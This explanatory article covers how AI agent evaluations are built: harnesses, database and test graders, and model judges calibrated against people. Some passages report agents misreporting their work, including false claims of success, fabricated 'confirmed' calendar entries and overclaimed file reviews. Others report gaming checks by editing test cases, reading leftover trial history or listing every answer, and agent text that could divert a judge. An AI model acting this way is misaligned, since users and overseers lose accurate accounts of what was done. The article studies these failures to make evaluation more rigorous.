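# Evaluating AI agents on realistic tasks: harnesses, outcome checks and model judges calibrated against people

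## What is being run and what is being scored

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it call tools to work toward a goal over many steps. A tool is anything the software offers the model as a command, such as a database query, a web browser or a payment system. Evaluators measure how often an agent gets its work right by giving it realistic tasks and scoring the results.

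This is harder than marking an exam question, which takes one prompt, one reply and an answer key. An agent changes things as it works, and an early mistake can spoil every later step. Researchers now write many tests for agents. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, surveyed 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a test for language models. The share aimed at agents rose from 9% in the first eight months of 2024 to 28% in the same months of 2026. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the papers and Wang did not measure its accuracy, but the rise is too large for small errors to explain.

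### One cancellation, from request to score

Our example is an invented airline whose rules follow the policy that *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the customer-service agents it tests. A customer may cancel an unused ticket only if she bought it in the last 24 hours, the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or her travel insurance covers the reason. Our customer bought an economy seat nine days ago, without insurance, and wants a refund because her plans have changed. The agent should leave the booking unchanged and issue no refund.

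The agent plans to find the booking, compare it with the policy and then act. It calls a lookup tool and receives the record, but it overlooks the purchase date and calls the cancellation tool. The airline's engineers have set up a second language model to check every such call against the policy before it takes effect. This model objects that the booking is an economy fare, nine days old and uninsured. The agent drops the call, revises its plan and writes to the customer that it cannot cancel. The evaluators' own program runs only after the conversation ends. It checks the database, finds the booking active and no refund issued, and records a pass.

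Without the second model, the mistake would have gone through. Barres and colleagues warn the agent in its policy that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules, so the agent has to check them.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines most of the terms used in this example. A **task** is one test with a defined start and criteria for success. Here it consists of the customer's request, the policy and a database in a known condition. A **trial** is one attempt at the task. The distinction matters because a language model's output varies from run to run. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of that year. It completed about 61% of retail tasks in a single trial, but the chance that it would complete a task in all eight of eight trials was only about 25%.

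The **transcript** records every message, tool call and tool result in a trial. The **outcome** is the state of the environment when the trial ends, such as the database row that holds the booking. **Ground truth** is the reference that defines a correct outcome, fixed independently of the agent and any judge. A **grader** is anything that assigns a verdict or score to a trial.

Engineers use the word "harness" for two pieces of software. The **agent harness**, also called a scaffold, gives the model its tools and context and runs it in a loop. The **evaluation harness** sets up tasks, runs the agent, records what happens, grades the result and adds up the scores. As Anthropic points out, anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and its agent harness together, so the same model can score differently in a different agent harness.

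The airline's second language model is an **inner judge**, meaning that the agent sees its verdict and uses it to revise the work during the trial. The program that opened the database afterwards is an **outside grader**, which produces the reported score and gives the agent no feedback. The inner judge is part of the system under test, so if it lets a forbidden cancellation through, the score should fall. If one model did both jobs, the agent could revise its work until that model approved it, and the same model would then score it. Wang describes a test with this kind of feedback, Asuka-Bench, in which a coding agent builds a web page, a model-based evaluator judges how the page behaves in a browser, and the agent revises its code in response.

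### Why the transcript is not the outcome

The airline trial could have ended in other ways.

| Agent's last message | Booking at the end | Verdict from the database row alone |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't cancel this booking." | Active | Pass |
| "Your booking is cancelled." | Cancelled | Fail |
| "Your booking is cancelled." | Active | Pass |

In the middle row, the message is true, but the trial still fails because the policy forbade the cancellation. In the bottom row, the agent withdrew the call after the inner judge objected and still sent the same message. The database is therefore correct, but the customer is waiting for a refund that will never come. If telling her the truth is one of the criteria for success, the grader has passed a failed trial, which is called a **false pass**. Yao and colleagues guard against part of this problem by also searching the agent's messages for facts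 the customer needed. They still caution that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent could, for example, process a return without first getting the customer's consent.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. Suppose the customer does have insurance and is entitled to cancel. The agent reports the cancellation as done, but the row never changes. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls this "false success" and looks for it in 9,876 recorded τ²-bench trials by agents from eight model families. In the airline tasks, 45% of the failed trials ended with a message claiming success, compared with 3% in the telecom tasks. The simulated telecom customer can check her phone's status herself, which may explain the lower share, but Advani warns that 15 cases in one domain are too few to establish the cause.

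A false claim of success can lead to false records. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a flight-booking agent that announced success without taking the web page snapshot that would have confirmed it. The agent then added two events to a real calendar, with a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking process was complete. Someone who found the calendar entries would have taken them for independent evidence of the booking.

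An agent's final report can contradict its own transcript. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then checked the tool calls to see which files the agents had read. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs the report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. A grader that reads only the final report would miss this. A grader that reads the whole transcript would catch it, but can't verify a database change that leaves no trace there. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), which grades agents from transcripts, acknowledges this limitation.

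### Two meanings of "closed loop"

Writers on evaluation use "closed loop" for two unrelated things.

One usage concerns the environment and is clearest in research on self-driving cars. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, define open-loop evaluation as comparing a single predicted path with a reference. In closed-loop evaluation, the car carries out its plan step by step and the surroundings react. Every frame of a recorded drive shows a place that a human driver reached, so the model's errors never take it anywhere else. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, measured how many failures open-loop evaluation can hide. On recorded frames, the plans of four leading driving models made the turn in 86 to 95% of cases. When the same models drove by themselves in simulators and were judged by a more lenient rule, they passed between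 9 and 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator. Turning the car four degrees toward its weaker side at the entrance to a junction made the models fail a fifth to a third of the turns that they otherwise passed.

Scores from logs can be useful, depending on what they measure. Wang and colleagues found no significant relation between the older measure, distance from the recorded path, and results in closed-loop driving. A newer score leaves out that distance and rates the planned path on factors such as collisions and progress. It ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as the simulator did (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). But eight systems is a small sample, and one very cautious system fell from third place to fifth because the simulator penalised slow driving.

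For the airline agent, an open-loop test would replay a recorded conversation between a customer and a human clerk. At each turn, the evaluator would compare the agent's next step with the clerk's, then continue the recording regardless of what the agent did. If the agent wrongly cancelled the booking, the booking would still exist at the next turn.

Researchers have used tests of this kind on agents that operate phone and web screens. A score from a log can be too low or too high, and the score alone doesn't show which. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that several actions can be right at a given moment while the recording contains only one, so matching against it marks good actions as wrong. *MobiBench* (2025) fails an agent's whole task after one wrong step, although a live agent could go back and recover. The same recordings contain no crashes or pop-ups, which makes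 the task easier than real use. A test with a fixed list of tasks can still be closed-loop. The airline task starts from the same request and the same database every time, but the customer and the database respond to what the agent does.

The other usage concerns what happens after the scoring. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, call ordinary one-off scoring "open-loop" because nobody checks whether the score is right and nothing makes sure that it changes the agent. They propose an outer loop, in which findings become fixes to the agent, and an inner loop, in which audits correct the evaluators. (Their inner loop is not an inner judge. It changes the evaluation between rounds, whereas an inner judge changes the agent's work during a trial.)

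Their own business-analysis agent shows why the evaluators need correcting. To save money, the first round of grading gave the model judges only the beginning and end of long answers, and an audit found that they received a median of about 6% of a long report's text. When the judges graded the full text of the same 20 reports, the average score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the share judged free of contradictions fell from 90% to 5%. The evidence for the outer loop is weaker because none of the proposed fixes had gone live. The audits also compared models with other models rather than with people, so they could show that the judges were consistent but not that they were right.

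An evaluation can be closed-loop in either sense without the other. From here on, "closed loop" on its own means that the environment responds to the agent.

### Programs, models and people as graders

A program is the cheapest grader and the most consistent, since it returns the same verdict every time it is given the same database row. But it can check only what somebody thought to specify, and it rejects good work that takes an unexpected form. Anthropic gives an example from τ²-bench, where its model Claude Opus 4.5 solved a customer's booking problem by using a loophole it found in an airline's policy. The trial counted as a failure under the task as written, although by Anthropic's account the customer got a better solution.

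A **model judge**, a language model used as a grader, can assess things that are hard to put into code, such as whether a refusal was polite or an explanation clear. It costs more to run than a program and may give different verdicts on the same work. Advani gave transcripts to five judge models and asked whether the agent had completed its task. No judge scored above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when given the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as proof of success. All five are older models, so current ones may do better, but even a more capable judge can't check a database row that isn't included in its input.

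People can grade the widest range of tasks and usually serve as the standard for the other two. But they are slow and expensive, and experts can disagree about open-ended work such as a research report. In Wang's survey, the share of papers that used human judges fell from 9.8% to 4.7% between the 2024 and 2026 periods, while the share that used model judges rose from 25.8% to 40.3% and the share that ran code or inspected the environment rose from 16.9% to 28.4%.

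Many evaluations combine graders. Smyth and colleagues used a program to list the files an agent had read, then gave the list and the agent's report to a model judge, which decided whether the report was misleading. The airline could likewise use a program to read the booking row and a model judge to compare the agent's last message with it.

The accuracy of the airline agent's score would then depend on several conditions. The policy and the customer's circumstances must allow only one correct outcome. The tools must work, and the database must start in the state the task describes. The program must compare the right row with the right value. The model judge must reach the same verdict on the agent's message as people would. If one condition fails, meeting the others does not make up for it. For example, if an earlier trial's cancellation is still in the database when a new trial begins,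 an agent that correctly refuses to cancel will fail, however good the policy and the judge are.

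## How a harness runs a task and checks the result

An evaluation harness runs every trial through the same steps, from building a fresh environment to adding the verdict to a total. Many errors that make a score inaccurate happen earlier, when someone writes the task.

### Writing the task

Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from failures they have already seen, for example in a bug tracker or support queue. The airline might start with a refund that its agent issued by mistake last month. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026), which covers the whole life of a test for agents, has stricter requirements. Domain experts should write or specify the tasks, which should have real business or industrial value and be near the limit of what leading models can do.

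The evaluators also have to write down what counts as success. In the airline example, the booking must stay active, no refund may go out, and the agent must tell the customer that she can't cancel. Each criterion has to follow from something the agent can read. Anthropic describes a failure to meet this requirement in Terminal-Bench, a set of technical jobs such as building the Linux kernel from source. If a task requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the tests check one particular location, an agent can write a working script and still fail.

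Under Anthropic's rule for avoiding this, two domain experts should independently reach the same verdict and be able to pass the task themselves. The airline's policy meets that standard because it sets a 24-hour limit. If it allowed customers to cancel "recently bought" tickets, two experienced clerks could disagree about a ticket bought two days ago, and the score would partly depend on which clerk had written the answer.

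A set of tasks containing only forbidden cancellations would reward an agent that refuses everybody, so the airline also needs a task in which a customer makes the same request but has insurance that covers her reason. Anthropic ran into a similar problem with web search in its Claude app, and wrote some questions that Claude should look up and others that it should answer from memory.

### A clean start for every trial

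Evaluators usually package the environment as a container, a sealed copy of an operating system with the files, programs and data the task needs. The airline's container would hold the booking database and the tools. Before each trial, the harness deletes the old container and starts a new one from the same image, so a cancellation from the previous trial can't carry over.

State carried over between trials can raise or lower an agent's score. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier trials. If the machine runs short of memory, several trials can fail together, which looks like a consistent weakness in the agent.

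A fresh container also shows whether a task works outside the machine where somebody built it. *BenchMeUp* (2026) describes a system in which agents build software engineering tests from a researcher's written specification. The system replays the agent's scripts in a new container to check that each stage is complete. In 108 of 198 instances, a stage that had worked in the agent's container failed in the new one, most often because the build relied on something the agent had installed or left in the original.

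The reset has to include the date. Suppose the airline's evaluators add a customer who bought her ticket 20 hours ago and may therefore cancel. If the database stores a fixed purchase time while the agent reads the real clock, the correct answer changes a few hours after the evaluators finish writing the task. They can prevent this by freezing the clock in a container. They can't do the same for the live web, where Anthropic notes that the ground truth for research agents shifts as the pages they consult change. A saved copy of the web gives repeatable scores but slowly goes out of date. Steunebrink counts this trade-off among the main engineering problems in building environments, along with working tools, isolated state and security.

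### What the agent must not see

The agent needs the request, the policy and the tools, but it should have no access to the reference solution, the expected database or the grading code. If these are in the same container as the agent, an agent with a command line can read or change them. In their slides, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) include "test case modification" among the flaws they newly identified in published tests. Evaluators can prevent this by copying the grading files in after the agent has stopped, or by grading in a second container.

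An agent that can't see the tests still needs a way to check its own work. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) evaluates agents that write control software for small devices. The evaluators first write an engineering plan that covers the intended behaviour, safety constraints, abnormal conditions and acceptance criteria. The agent gets a plain-text brief and never sees the hidden tests. It also gets visible tools, places to put its own tests and ways to run its program, because telling an agent to verify its work is of little use if it has no means of doing so.

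Once evaluators publish a test, its tasks may end up in the training data of later models. Keeping the tasks private reduces that risk but makes outside review difficult. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, 2026), a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, argues for open methods. *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (Park, 2026) summarises the guide in Korean and gives its reasons. For 98.2% of pairings of a model with a test, only one organisation has reported a score. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, says that 60% of its October 2026 index rests on private tests or withheld answers. The guide recommends protecting the questions where necessary but publishing the harness, the grading method and the reasons behind the design. Google DeepMind has piloted another arrangement, in which secure hardware hides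 the test prompts from the model's developer and the model's weights from the tester.

### Limits, endings and logs

A stuck agent can keep trying, and every attempt costs money, so the harness limits the number of turns, the running time, and the amount of text processed or money spent. Anthropic's sample refund task, for example, allows ten turns.

These caps affect what the score means. According to Park, an audit of Terminal-Bench found that the gap between two agent harnesses shrank when each task got more time. So a score under a strict time limit reflects speed as well as ability. That may suit the airline, whose customers are waiting for an answer, but is harder to justify for an agent that works overnight. Costs can also continue after the agent stops if a rented model server stays on. *harbor-hf*, a tool for running large evaluations on Hugging Face's computers, includes an independent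 watchdog that pauses such servers if the controlling program crashes.

A trial ends when the agent hands in its work, the customer closes the conversation, the agent reaches a limit or something crashes. The harness should record which of these happened, because they need to be handled differently. If the booking server goes down by itself, the agent isn't at fault, but an evaluator who discards every crashed trial will also discard those in which the agent caused the crash. Deciding which trials to discard is safer before seeing the results.

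The harness usually logs the transcript, the time taken and the amount of text processed. Anthropic recommends reading many transcripts to see whether a failed agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution.

### Simulated customers

In τ-bench and τ²-bench, the airline task is a conversation in which a second language model plays the customer. The evaluators give this model private instructions that say who the customer is, what she wants and what she knows. It replies to the agent until her request is settled, then signals that the conversation is over. People could play the part more naturally, but hiring them for hundreds of conversations after every change to the agent would be slow and expensive.

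The model playing the customer may depart from its instructions, which can make a good agent fail or a bad one pass. Suppose the customer should accept the refusal and then ask to add a suitcase. If the model ends the conversation before asking, the agent never adds the suitcase to the database and fails through no fault of its own. In another task, the customer should insist twice that the airline make an exception. If the model accepts the first refusal, an agent that would have given in under pressure passes. These errors may not cancel out, so to estimate their effect, someone has to compare transcripts with the private instructions and count the departures that could have changed the result.

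Evaluators can give the model that plays the customer less room to improvise. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check her own phone, and she reads its state from the environment instead of making it up. Barres and colleagues report that this made the simulation more faithful. A model that follows its instructions perfectly may still behave unlike real customers, who can be vague, impatient or mistaken about what they bought. Finding out how much that matters would require comparing the simulation with real conversations.

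### Comparing the database with a replayed solution

After the trial, the grader compares the outcome with the ground truth. For tasks that change records, Yao and colleagues introduced a replay method in τ-bench. The evaluators write down the tool calls that a correct clerk would make to change the database. For the insured customer, who is entitled to cancel, that is a single cancellation with a refund to the original card. The harness runs these calls on a clean copy of the starting database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind, and the two must match.

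This method doesn't restrict how the agent completes the task. The agent can look up the booking five times or ask its questions in an unusual order without affecting the result. The comparison also covers changes that nobody thought to forbid. If the agent cancels the right booking but also cancels the customer's return flight by mistake, the databases differ and the trial fails. A check of only the first booking would have missed the second cancellation.

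However, the method accepts only one final state. If the customer asks to move to "a flight on Friday" and there are four, the agent fails unless it picks the one in the reference solution. Evaluators have to write the request so that only one flight fits, for example by asking for the cheapest direct flight on Friday.

### Hidden tests for code

When the task is to repair a program, the grader can check the repair by running unit tests, short pieces of code that each call one part of the program and compare the result with the expected one. SWE-bench Verified uses reported problems from popular Python projects. A repair passes only if the tests that failed before now succeed and the tests that succeeded before still do.

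Anthropic's sample coding task shows why both kinds of test are necessary. Its login page accepts an empty password. One hidden test submits an empty password, and it must fail on the original code and pass after the repair. Suppose a second test submits a correct password and must pass both before and after the repair. An agent could pass the first test by rejecting every login, but it would then fail the second. The evaluators should run both tests on the original code first. If the empty-password test already passes there, it doesn't detect the fault.

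*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) applies the same idea to software that grows in stages. Each task starts from an exact version of a project and at least two public user requests that point in a common direction. At each stage, the tests cover the new behaviour and how it interacts with what the agent built earlier. Tests still only cover the cases somebody wrote, so a repair that blocks an empty password but accepts a missing one will pass unless another test checks for a missing password.

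### Files, applications and required facts

For agents that operate a browser or a desktop, the grader inspects what the software has stored. Anthropic gives two examples. WebArena, a set of browser tasks, checks a shop's records to confirm that an order exists, because a confirmation page can appear without one. OSWorld, which gives the agent a whole desktop, uses scripts that open files, application settings and databases after the task. A script that checks too little can pass a failed task. For example, if a user wants a spreadsheet saved as a PDF, a script that checks only the file's name will accept an empty file.

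Some tasks ask only for information and change nothing. If the customer wants to know how much she would get back, the grader can search the agent's reply for the correct amount, say $327. It should also accept "327 dollars" and "$327.00". An agent could pass this check by listing every amount in the fare table, and the slides by Zhu and colleagues include this trick among the ways to pass τ-bench. To prevent it, evaluators can require a single amount in a separate field or fail a reply that offers several. For a long research report, they can list the key facts that a good answer must contain, but they usually need a model judge to decide whether a paragraph states a fact in different words.

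None of these checks covers the steps the agent took. Anthropic recommends this in general, because agents often find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect, and a test for an exact sequence of tool calls would reject those approaches. Its own sample refund task does require a call that verifies the customer's identity, but this is consistent with the general advice. Verifying identity is part of the job, not just a designer's habit like the order of lookups, and a refund to the wrong person can leave the database in the same state as the reference solution would.

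### From verdicts to a score

One trial may produce several verdicts, for example on the database, the message and the agent's politeness. Evaluators can require all of them to pass, weight each one and set a threshold for the total, or combine the two methods. Anthropic favours partial credit for tasks with several parts, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit would be a mistake for the forbidden cancellation, because an agent that explains the policy well but still issues the refund has cost the airline the full fare.

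The harness then averages the scores over trials and tasks, which can hide important differences. Suppose the airline test has ten cancellation requests that should be refused and ten that should be granted. An agent that refuses everyone scores 50%, as does an agent that handles half of each group correctly. The first agent needs to learn when to allow a cancellation, but the second agent's problem is less obvious. Steunebrink therefore wants tests to produce diagnostic results as well as a mean. He also sorts grading criteria by which part of the work they cover, how they are verified, how they are scored and where they came from.

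### Testing the test

Evaluators can find many faults before they run any agents by grading work whose quality they already know. They start with the reference solution, which must pass. If it does, the task is solvable and the grader accepts at least one correct answer. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the cause is most often a broken task.

A grader that passes everything would also pass the reference solution, so evaluators also need to test the grader on work that should fail. The simplest way is to run an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. This can happen in the airline example because the database should stay unchanged when a cancellation is forbidden, and an agent that does nothing doesn't change it.

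| Attempt at the forbidden cancellation | Database check alone | Database and message checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the booking, refuses and tells the customer | Pass | Pass |
| Does nothing | Pass | Fail |
| Sends every customer the same refusal | Pass | Pass |

Requiring a message catches the idle agent. The bottom row shows a shortcut, which is a method that gets the expected result without doing the work. On this task it looks the same as a correct refusal. It fails only on the twin task, where the customer is entitled to cancel, so the evaluators have to try their shortcuts on the whole set of tasks.

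People still have to read the tasks. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, human reviewers inspect the requirements, run the reference solution for every stage and confirm that the tests enforce the behaviour a user would see. They review the tasks again after trial runs with agents, and any defect goes back to the stage of construction that caused it. Automatic replay can't replace this review because, as *BenchMeUp* acknowledges, a check written by an agent can run perfectly in a fresh container and still be incorrect. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which describes the upkeep of Terminal-Bench, concludes that even extensive checks before release don't remove the need for later repairs, and that the repairs need checking too.

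### Hugging Face's Raman task

The Hugging Face guide follows one task through this process. It rebuilds an existing Terminal-Bench task in eight steps for an imagined physics laboratory that wants an agent to analyse its measurements of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The guide advises evaluators to reuse public tasks and tools and put the effort they save into domain knowledge and validation.

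The measurements are Raman spectra. A laser shines on the sample, and the instrument records how strongly the sample scatters light at different shifts in frequency. The result is a noisy curve with a few peaks, and the ratio between two of them indicates how many defects the graphene has. Fitting a peak means finding the smooth curve that best matches the noisy points around it, which gives the peak's position, width and height.

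Park sets out the parts of the evaluation and the file or program that supplies each one:

| Part | In the Raman example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Task | `instruction.md` | Gives the agent its instructions and the expected output |
| Environment | A Hugging Face sandbox | Provides a fixed container to work in |
| Agent harness | Terminus-2 | Turns the model's replies into shell commands |
| Reference solution | `solution/solve.sh` | Solves the task by a known method |
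| Grader | `tests/test.sh` | Checks the final state or saved output after the trial |
| Transcript | `agent/trajectory.json` | Records messages, commands and results |
| Evaluation harness | Harbor | Runs the trials and collects scores and transcripts |

Before trusting the grader, the authors tested it with a script that read the peak heights straight off the curve without fitting. The script got the expected defect ratio on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. A ratio can be right even when both heights are wrong. If the true heights are 300 and 1,000 and a script reads both 5% too high, it gets 315 and 1,050, and the ratio is still 0.30. The authors therefore made the grader check the fitted values for each peak as well.

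They then ran six models, with three trials on each task. One of them, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, failed 13 of its 24 trials. The transcripts showed that the model had produced no result file in 11 of those failures and a wrong fit in only two. In the 13 trials where it did deliver a file, the fit was right 11 times. That 85% isn't its real success rate, because the spectra for which it delivered nothing may have been the hard ones, and a laboratory can't use the agent's work if it receives no file. A developer should first find out why the files went missing, which could address eleven failures, before trying to improve the model's curve fitting, as the score alone might suggest.

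The eight synthetic spectra are meant as a development set. Eight is enough to expose a bad grader but too few to rank six models with confidence. The set also can't show how any of the models would handle the laboratory's own samples.

### Harbor and Inspect

Evaluators can use an existing harness instead of writing their own. Harbor, the open-source harness in the Raman example, has a standard format for tasks and graders, runs each trial in a container and can spread trials over several cloud providers. It also has a registry of existing tests, including Terminal-Bench 2.0. To make runs repeatable, its companion *harbor-hf* won't start one until the evaluator has specified the exact version of the code, the models, the container images and every task. Otherwise, a change to an image between two runs could look like a change in the agent.

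Such tools also make large tests practical for people with little equipment. In *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub*, Rogge (2026) reports running six open models on Google's Physical-Engineering's Last Exam using only Hugging Face's computers. Each task is a container holding a whole project, sometimes with several applications, and a model may make hundreds of tool calls. Rogge says a run like this usually takes a workstation, several paid accounts and a laptop left on for a day.

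Inspect is an open-source Python framework from the UK AI Security Institute. An evaluator combines a dataset of tasks, a "solver" (a single model call or a full agent) and a "scorer" (Inspect's name for a grader). The framework runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, enforces limits on messages, text and time, and saves a log that people can browse. The institute also publishes a catalogue of ready-made tests, such as APPS, which has 5,000 Python programming problems. Some of these tests come from Harbor's registry, including the 200 problems of AutoCodeBench, so evaluators who use Inspect can also run tests written for Harbor.

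Inspect can also apply a new grader to saved logs, so an evaluator who finds a grading error doesn't have to run every trial again. This works only if the log contains what the corrected grader needs. A saved conversation is enough to recheck what the airline's agent told the customer, but if the harness deleted the database along with its container, nobody can check the refund.

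## How a model judge is built and calibrated against people

The airline needs a model judge to decide whether its agent's last message is a clear refusal, because nobody can list every possible phrasing for a program to check. Anthropic advises teams to use programs where possible, model judges where programs aren't enough, and people occasionally to check both.

Checking how well a model judge's verdicts match those of people who know the job takes longer than writing the judge's prompt. Evaluators first write the criteria, draw a sample of trials that includes enough failures, and have at least two people label each trial without seeing the judge's verdict. They then resolve disagreements between the labelers, tune the judge on one part of the sample, and measure its agreement with the human labels on the other. They repeat the check whenever the judge, the agent or the tasks change.

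### Criteria and the form of the verdict

The rule that two experts should reach the same verdict also applies to a judge's criteria. Experts could disagree about whether "the agent communicated well". "The message makes clear that the booking is still active" is a better criterion because a reader can point to the words that satisfy it.

Evaluators also have to choose between one overall score and a series of yes/no questions. Overall scores tend to be unstable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested this by having judge models rate each response ten times. At least one rating in five differed from the score that the model gave most often, and the models often gave better and worse answers the same score. Newer models may be steadier, but a developer still can't tell from a 7 out of 10 what the agent did wrong.

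With yes/no questions, evaluators can compare the judge with people one criterion at a time. If the judge matches the clerks on clarity but not on politeness, only the politeness question needs work. Anthropic suggests a separate judge for each dimension. One reason to do this, according to the first version of *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), is that a model that assesses everything in a single pass tends to return coarse scores that miss particular faults.

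Separate questions cost more to run, and they cover only what somebody thought to ask. A message could satisfy every criterion and still insult the customer. Evaluators can add an open question about any other problems, but then someone has to read the answers.

Anthropic also recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the evidence to decide, so it doesn't invent a reason. Evaluators then need a rule for scoring those trials. If they count every "Unknown" as a failure, the agent loses marks for gaps in the log. If they drop those trials, the score may cover only the easy ones. Having a person grade them avoids both problems, as long as there are few enough to grade by hand.

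### What evidence the judge receives

A judge that receives only the agent's last message can assess whether it is clear and has the right tone, but not whether it is true. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that read each step caught many faults, such as calls to the wrong tool, that a judge shown only how the trial ended missed. Even a full transcript may omit the final state of the database, so the airline's evaluators should also give the judge the booking row.

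The judge also needs the policy, or it may apply what it has learned about airlines in general. A reference answer helps when the judge couldn't work out the right answer itself, but it may lead the judge to mark down a correct answer that takes a different form.

More evidence isn't always better. Advani found that an agent's own account of its work can sway a judge, and a full transcript includes that account. The airline's judge needs little more than the last message and the booking row to check whether that message is true.

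The people who label the trials should work from the same material as the judge. In *MedConsultBench* (2026), which tests agents on medical consultations, the clinicians used the same rubric as the model judge. If the airline's clerks could open the database while the judge read only the transcript, low agreement might only reflect the judge's missing evidence. If neither could open it, they might agree on every trial but make the same mistakes.

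The format of the evidence also affects the verdicts. Ren and Ahn's judges scored full reports lower than shortened ones, so a comparison of the judges with people on one format wouldn't have applied to the other. *Skill Coverage* (2026), which measures how much of an agent's written instructions a set of tests exercises, fixes both the evidence format and the judge's prompt before using the judge on the full set of trials.

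### One judge or a panel

A panel of judges can reduce random errors. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 20% of trials. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 10%. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong on 20%, at three times the cost. Evaluators can estimate how much a panel would help by checking whether its members are wrong on the same human-labelled trials.

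Some panels discuss the case before voting. Each judge reads the others' reasons and may revise its verdict, which can bring out an objection that the rest missed. You et al. warn that discussion can also suppress a correct minority view. If evaluators keep the independent first-round verdicts, they can check whether discussion moved the panel toward or away from the human labels.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

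The judges described so far read a fixed set of material. A tool-using judge can gather more before deciding, for example by running code, searching the web or querying a database. In their January version, You and colleagues distinguish three levels of independence. A "procedural" judge follows a set sequence of checks, a "reactive" judge chooses its next check based on the last result, and a "self-evolving" judge also revises its own criteria as it works.

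Giving a judge tools to look up bookings adds little when a program already compares the whole database with the result of a replayed solution. Tools are more useful when the right checks depend on what the agent did, as with a research report whose claims are different every time.

The evidence that tools make judges more accurate is mixed. In the November version of their survey, You and colleagues compared tool-using and multi-step judges with ordinary ones on three tests that use fixed pairs of answers, and found "no uniform agentic advantage". On one of these tests, RM-Bench, the best tool-using judge scored 83.7% and the best ordinary judge 73.9%, but the other four multi-step judges scored below all three ordinary ones. On JudgeBench, an ordinary judge was slightly ahead, at 67.7% to 66.7%. All the judges were small models, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tests also supply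 the answers in advance, which leaves a judge little to gain from looking things up, so the results don't settle whether tools help a judge grade agents.

The drawbacks are easier to establish. Each extra check takes time and money. A judge may investigate the wrong claim or misread a search result, then produce a verdict that looks well supported. The agent's text may contain instructions that divert the judge. A judge that can write to the database could also change the outcome it is supposed to grade, which the airline can prevent by giving it a read-only copy. Self-evolving judges are also harder to calibrate, because a comparison with people applies only to the criteria the judge was using at the time.

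### Drawing the sample and labelling it

*Skill Coverage* sets the sample size in advance and draws from the full population of cases rather than a convenient subset. However, if the agent usually succeeds, a purely random sample will contain few failures, so evaluators will learn little about how often the judge misses one.

One solution is to draw more heavily from the trials that the judge marked as failures. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits set for a job, drew half of one sample from trials where its judge had found a violation and half from trials where it had not, then weighted the results to match the population. *MedConsultBench* also sampled its 200 cases by predicted success or failure, and by medical specialty.

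The weighting can change the result a great deal. Suppose the judge passed 900 of 1,000 trials and failed 100, and the evaluators draw 50 from each group. Human reviewers find that the agent failed in five of the 50 trials the judge passed and in 40 of the 50 it failed. In the sample, the judge caught 40 of 45 failures, or 89%. But each sampled pass represents 18 trials, and each sampled fail represents two. In the full set, the judge therefore missed about 90 failures and caught about 80, or 47% of the total.

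The labellers shouldn't know which group a trial came from, because the judge's verdict might influence theirs. They should also work separately at first. In *Skill Coverage*, two people label the sample, and the evaluators check that the two agree before running the judge. If two people can't apply a criterion consistently, the evaluators need to rewrite it before testing whether a model can apply it.

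Some disagreements will remain. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four graduate students labelled each trial of a phone-operating agent and settled their differences by discussion. *MedConsultBench* gives disputed cases to a third, senior clinician. Discussion can correct an oversight, such as a screenshot that one person missed, but the more confident person may also prevail. A third person who decides alone avoids that but applies their own reading of the criteria. In either case, the evaluators should keep the original labels to measure how much people disagree.

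### Reading the results of 100 trials

Suppose the airline's clerks and the judge have each graded the same 100 randomly drawn trials, with these results:

| | People: pass | People: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 74 | 8 | 82 |
| Judge: fail | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of trials on which the two verdicts match. Here it is 74 plus 12, or 86%. That is only six points above the 80% a judge would score by passing every trial without reading it.

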